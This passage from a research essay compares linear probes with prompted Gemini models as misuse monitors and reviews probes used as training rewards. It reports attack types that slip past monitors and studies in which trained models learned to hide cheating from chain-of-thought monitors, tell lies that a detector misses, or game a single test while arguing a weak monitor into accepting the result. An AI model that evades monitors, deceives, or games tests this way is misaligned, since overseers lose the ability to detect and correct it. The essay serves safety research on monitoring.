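| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Best AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
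| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 2.21% |

The more complex probes clearly did better than the linear ones, but the comparison may be somewhat unfair because Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training set-up for larger probes. On a group of public data sets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944 and the best complex probes 0.975. When the test data resemble the training data, a well-trained linear probe therefore scores only about 0.03 below the best complex probes. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the 99% of long attacks missed, since the averaging itself hides them.

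Anthropic's probe is linear and uses a running average, much like the probe that raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Anthropic's differs in its training loss and in using every layer, while Google's probes use only one. The test on 7,000 exchanges cut each one off at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic's probe performs on exchanges of a million tokens.

### The probe against Gemini as its own monitor

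The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than the prompted language models. Kramár and colleagues call it better than those models in one place and comparable to them in another. In their full results, it beats Flash Lite, but Flash and Pro have slightly lower error. The error bars are wide, so "comparable" is the safer description.

The averages hide large differences between types of attack. These are the shares that each classifier missed:

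| Type of harmful prompt | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Requests disguised by another language model | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

A cascade again did better than the probe or the language model alone. Google's version uses the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and the language model's verdict otherwise. To set the two thresholds, the researchers start with the language model judging every case, then move cases to the probe from both ends of its score range. At each step, they choose the end that adds less error per language model call saved. Moving cases to the probe can reduce the total error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

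When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. One version had a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the error bars overlap here too.

Work by Kramár and colleagues informed Google's decision to put probes into the public versions of Gemini. But they say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They cite researchers who argue that preventing such attacks is extremely hard and may be impossible.

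### Why robustness might need a complex classifier

Theory gives a reason to worry about simple classifiers under attack, and it comes mostly from research on images. An attacker who changes every pixel very slightly can often make a neural network misclassify a picture that looks the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks against the worst such change:

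$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The attacker picks the change δ, from an allowed set *S*, that makes the network's loss *L* on image *x* with label *y* as large as possible. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to make this worst-case loss small.

Mądry and colleagues found that a small network could learn to read handwritten digits well, but when they trained it against strong attacks, it gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks did learn under this training, and the best one still read about 89% of digits correctly under the strongest attack tested. One reason is that a boundary that stays well away from every point may have to bend. A straight line may separate two groups of points but pass so close to some of them that a small push carries them across.

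Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proved that such tasks exist. In his first construction, the label is +1 or −1, and the input is a long list of numbers, each of which equals the label 51% of the time and its opposite 49% of the time. Any one number is very weak evidence of the label, but the sign of the sum predicts it reliably when the list is long enough. With 40,000 numbers, the sum averages 800 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is wrong only about 3 times in 100,000.

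If an attacker can shift each number by up to 0.5 and makes every shift go against the label, the sum moves by 20,000 and the classifier is wrong every time. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. Rounding each number to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely.

| Classifier | No shifts | Random shifts | Attacker's shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number only | 51% | 51% | 51% |
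| Sum of all 40,000 | 99.997% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Sum after rounding | 99.997% | 99.997% | 99.997% |

Changing the weights wouldn't make the plain sum robust. For any weights, the attacker can lower the score by 0.5 times their total size, while the evidence for the right label averages at most 0.02 times that size. Nakkiran also proves that, for sums of some subset of the numbers, greater accuracy means less robustness. The classifier in the first row of the table is robust only because it hardly uses the evidence.

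The robust classifier in the first example only had to add rounding, but the second construction shows that a robust classifier sometimes has to be much more complex than a fragile one. The input contains a string of bits *z* and one extra number, and the label is *g*(*z*), where *g* is a function that no reasonably fast program can predict much better than chance. The extra number, which Nakkiran calls an "easy but fragile" feature, reveals the label but is so small that an attacker can erase it. A classifier that reads this number is perfectly accurate until someone attacks, while a robust classifier has to compute *g*, which can take exponentially longer.

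These constructions show that robustness can require complexity, but not how often it does. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2019) had argued that the task itself can make accuracy and robustness conflict, in which case a more complex classifier wouldn't help. Nakkiran replies that people seem to classify images robustly, so robust image classifiers must exist.

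Experiments after Mądry's have had mixed results. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to another kind. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that complexity helped against four gradient-based attacks, but that simpler models could do better against a fifth attack that uses only the classifier's scores. Networks may also not use the capacity they have. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained against attacks still relied only on the simplest features available, and their accuracy fell to chance when the attacks were strong enough to destroy those features.

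### Whether the argument applies to a probe

Nakkiran's first construction seems to describe a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, but people who use Claude or Gemini can't shift each activation separately. They choose words, and the network computes the activations from those words. If an attacker could shift every activation slightly in a chosen direction, the shifts would add up and the probe would fail.

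The language model could also serve the same purpose as the rounding step. If it represents many wordings of a request in nearly the same way, rewording the request will barely change the probe's score. Nakkiran's robust classifier is a plain sum of processed inputs, as is a probe on a language model. The probe has few parameters, but the whole calculation from text to score is as complex as the language model, so the theorem about linear classifiers doesn't apply to that calculation.

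The network may not remove the differences an attacker can create. Nobody trained it to do so for the probe, and it may magnify some small changes in wording. When McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency" from a harmless question, their probe reversed its classification. This is closer to the second construction, with the word as an easy but fragile feature that usually gives the right answer.

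Attackers still need the model to understand a request well enough to give a useful answer, a limit that neither construction includes. A probe that detected this understanding would be hard to evade. Google's tests with disguised requests suggest that its probe often detects something else. The researchers kept only disguised requests that still drew a harmful response, so the model had understood them, yet the selected probe missed 42.5%. Prompted Flash missed about half as many, which fits the idea that a more complex classifier is more robust. But Pro, which is more capable than Flash, missed 33.9%, so greater capability did not always make a monitor harder to fool.

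## Linear probes used as a training signal

People who attack Claude or Gemini can change only the words that the network processes, but training changes the network itself. If a developer uses a linear probe's score as a reward, the score is

$$s = w \cdot h_\theta(x, y) + b$$

where $h_\theta(x, y)$ is the list of activations that a network with weights θ computes for prompt *x* and answer *y*. A neural reward model with a linear head has the same form, but its θ normally stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can raise its score only by writing a different answer. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, θ changes at every training step. The same answer can then get a different score later in training, and a better score may reflect a change in the activations and not in the behaviour.

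In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two ways to train on a probe's score. The developer can add the score to the reward, so that training uses only the score each answer got, or put it in the loss, so that training calculates how each of the model's weights affects the score and adjusts the weights accordingly. The second method puts much more direct pressure on the probe. It is safer to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that the score depends only on the text.

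Models trained directly against a probe can learn to evade it. The favourable results come mostly from probes on frozen networks or on networks other than the policy. In an early example, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) used a linear probe to find signs of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) inside a reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward. Optimising for the new reward made several open models less sycophantic.

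### Rewarding a model for correcting its mistakes

The most ambitious use of probes as rewards comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to deal with its own hallucinations, meaning false claims that it presents as fact. Training works like this:

1. The policy writes a long factual answer, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes it. One probe marks the factual claims, and a second estimates the chance that each is false.
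2. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the policy has to review the claim. It can maintain, retract or correct it, and it writes 32 alternative responses.
3. The frozen copy processes these responses. A third probe scores the corrections and a fourth scores the retractions, which can earn at most 0.65, against 0.95 for a correction.
4. The frozen copy also judges the responses as text. An illegible response gets −0.2 and a vague one gets 0, whatever the probe's score.

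To get labels for the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check about 5 million claims with web search. Gemini found 23% of them unsupported, and it also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or retract the false ones. None of the four probes is linear. The one that marks claims is a small four-layer transformer, and the others use attention. They are simple only in the sense that they are small and cheap compared with Gemini. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, whereas the probes cost about $3,800.

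The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 hallucinations the original model would have produced, about 10 disappeared because the trained policy made fewer mistakes, and another 13 because the policy fixed or retracted them. Inserting the corrections into the answer while the policy was still writing it prevented another 35, since this seems to make the rest of the answer more careful. The 58% also depends on using the probes to pick the best of 32 responses at each correction.

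Training accounted for only part of this. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original Gemma showed a reduction comparable to the 31% the trained system achieved without them. Gemini also graded the final results using much the same prompts that had produced the training labels, so a systematic error in its fact-checking could have affected both. The researchers audited the labels by hand to guard against this.

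They then checked whether the reward probes still worked on the model they had helped to train. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 responses, and the share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same whether the probes used the frozen copy's activations or the trained policy's. The policy had not gamed the reward by making fewer claims, since it made 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time.

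This is good evidence that a moderate amount of training left the probes usable, but the check used a single random seed, and the policy had never been rewarded for changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change the result. On the trained policy, 85% of the hallucination probes' flags were correct, but the probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations.

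*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which is about systems that answer from retrieved documents, also freezes the classifier that supplies the reward. Its stated reason is to keep the reward function fixed while the policies change.

### Lie detectors in preference training

Training a model with a less accurate probe can make it deceptive. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this on about 65,000 artificial conversations, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts in the prompt. In one, an AI-powered app has recently recommended unsuitable content to children, and a company's finance chief asks it whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the recommendations, and the deceptive one denies that anything went wrong.

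The lie detector is a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted to 5% of the data. It helps to label the remaining pairs and plays no other part in training. The simulated labeller likes a convincing lie but punishes one that the detector exposes, so an undetected lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. (The paper puts the figure for a detected lie at 5%, but the formula gives 12%.)

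If the detector's recall is *t*, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

$$2(1 - t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

A model that lies indiscriminately earns less on average than the 1 it would earn for telling the truth whenever the detector's recall is above one third. At 57% recall, it earns an average of 0.29. A model that still lies most of the time must be telling the kinds of lies that the detector misses.

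Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels with two algorithms. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method used in the mathematics experiments, has the policy write new answers and scores them with a neural reward model trained on the labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the existing pairs and never tries out new answers. These are the results for three of the trained models, on 100 test prompts each:

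| Training algorithm | Detector's recall | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model was deceptive about 22% of the time, so two of the three models became more honest. With GRPO, deception jumped above 85% once the detector's recall fell below a threshold, which the paper gives as 60%, 70% or 75% in different places. With DPO, deception increased gradually as recall fell and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall, probably because the policy doesn't generate new answers during training and so is less likely to learn to exploit the detector's misses.

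The KL penalty also affected deception. With GRPO and a recall of about 70%, deception fell towards zero as the penalty increased. When the penalty's coefficient was below 0.05 (the default was 0.1), about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a recall of about 90%, the penalty made much less difference.

Improving one classifier can do harm if another supplies it with flawed labels. When Cundy and Gleave trained GRPO's reward model on the exact rewards instead of noisy preferences, it took a more sensitive lie detector to make the policy honest. The better reward model had learned more about which lies the detector would miss.

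The developer can raise recall by accepting more false alarms. This detector caught about 68% of lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%. A version designed to be easier to interpret, which used only sparse-autoencoder features with descriptions related to deception, performed worse, with an AUROC of 0.903 compared with 0.993 for the version that used raw activations.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in labelling only with recall above 90%, a strong KL penalty and preferably an algorithm like DPO. They also recommend a separate monitor that isn't used in training. The exact thresholds come from one data set, with a fixed rule in place of human labellers. Cundy and Gleave warn that developers of reasoning models now use much weaker KL penalties, which may make the safe settings impractical for the largest models. The detector read the original model's activations,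 so these experiments, like Goodfire's, don't show what happens when a policy can change the activations directly.

### Complex monitors in the same position

Training against a language-model monitor can also teach a model to evade it. According to the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for reasoning that a language-model monitor recognised as a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped making it obvious in its reasoning. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it hides the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, from automated graders during training. This prevents the graders from directly rewarding the model for making its reasoning look harmless.

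The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) that probes have an advantage over monitors that read text. A text monitor has to be capable enough to follow what the other model is doing, but a more capable monitor is harder to trust. A probe uses the monitored model's own activations, so it may keep up as models improve. To illustrate how a weak text monitor can fail, FAR.AI built a model that writes programs which pass a single test without doing the task, and that then defends this approach as the right one. Llama 3.1 8B accepted one such program as correct, although its instructions warned about exactly this trick. The example shows that an argument can fool a weak text monitor, but FAR.AI did not run a probe on the same case.

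Goodfire compared reward probes with a prompted language model, but only for selecting answers. The original Gemma generated 256 responses to each hallucination, and choosing among them with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than prompting Gemma to grade them from 1 to 10. However, the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, and Gemma was given only a prompt.

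Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared monitors as training signals. Gemma 3 1B wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and a monitor picked the least and most toxic replies to form a pair for DPO. The monitor was a neural text classifier, one linear probe, or the average of ten linear probes. After training, they tested how well other probes, fitted either before or after training, could detect toxicity in the model's activations.

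| Monitor used for labelling | Toxic replies (23% before training) | AUROC of earlier probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One linear probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten linear probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The text classifier's small lead in the first column means little, because the test had only 100 prompts and the same classifier judged the results. More surprisingly, the other columns show that toxicity was easier to detect after training on the probes' labels than after training on the classifier's labels. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features the probe uses because they help it learn to tell apart replies with different probe scores. They ran each version once and describe the results as noisy, so this finding may not replicate.

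They also tested the riskier arrangement by fine-tuning the model on toxic comments and adding the probe's score on the model's own activations to the loss as a penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. The probes used in the penalty became slightly less accurate, with AUROCs of 0.942 to 0.958 compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Newly fitted probes reached 0.957 to 0.973. Because the penalty changed behaviour so little, this is a weak test of whether probes stay accurate when a model is trained against them.

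None of these studies varied a monitor's complexity while holding everything else fixed. Wehner and Fritz's text classifier differs from their probes in input and training data as well as size. They also describe a study by Gupta and Jenner (2025), in which standard linear probes were vulnerable during reinforcement learning, but probes that use attention or take a maximum over tokens held up. This is some evidence for more elaborate probes, but taking a maximum requires no more fitted parameters than taking an average, so the advantage may come from how a probe combines tokens. A cleaner test would fit a linear probe, a larger probe and a whole language model to the same labels, process the same text through the same frozen network for all three, and train identical policies against each.

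### Whether to train against monitors at all

Critics of using probes as a training signal want to reserve monitors for detection. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a 2022 warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those tools to detect when a model is misbehaving.

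According to this argument, a monitor loses its value once a model has trained on it, as a test set does. Suppose one training run in ten produces a deceptive model, and a detector catches 90% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If the developer discards every flagged model, only about 1.1% of those that pass are deceptive. If the developer instead trains each flagged model until the detector stops flagging it, every model passes. Some of the deceptive models may have become honest, but the detector can no longer show which ones.

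Nanda accepts that this is the strongest concern, but he doesn't think it justifies avoiding the research. All training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's outputs but not on its activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify with activations, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows it is being watched. He also doubts that the research puts much at risk yet, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts.

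He also argues that a probe only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn, because training tends to find the easiest way to improve the score. Goodfire's results fit this account, and so do Cundy and Gleave's, where a more sensitive detector made honesty the easier option. But a developer may not know whether evading the probe or learning the behaviour is easier until after training, and needs a trustworthy detector to find out.

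Commenters on Nanda's post replied that a developer who trains on a model's outputs can still look for problems in its reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still examine the activations, but one who trains on the activations may have nothing left to check. One commenter also expected AI companies to adopt any such method that proved useful and assume it was harmless until someone showed otherwise. Nanda answered that activations can support many different tools, and that training against one probe may leave others intact. He worries more about refitting the probe repeatedly during training, which could eventually leave the model with nothing that a probe can detect.

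Nanda is less concerned about using a probe's score as a reward than about putting it in the loss. One commenter expected the reward to be riskier, arguing that training through the loss would probably make only the probe in use fail, while reinforcement learning might make other probes fail too. Nanda replied that someone should run the experiment.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes a compromise in which developers train on some monitors and reserve others for evaluation. This seems the most reasonable course on present evidence, but it works only if the reserved monitors fail in different ways from the ones used in training. Probes fitted to the same kind of data may not differ enough. FAR.AI hopes that lie detectors will eventually be robust enough to help make models honest as well as check them, but says "the research is not there yet".
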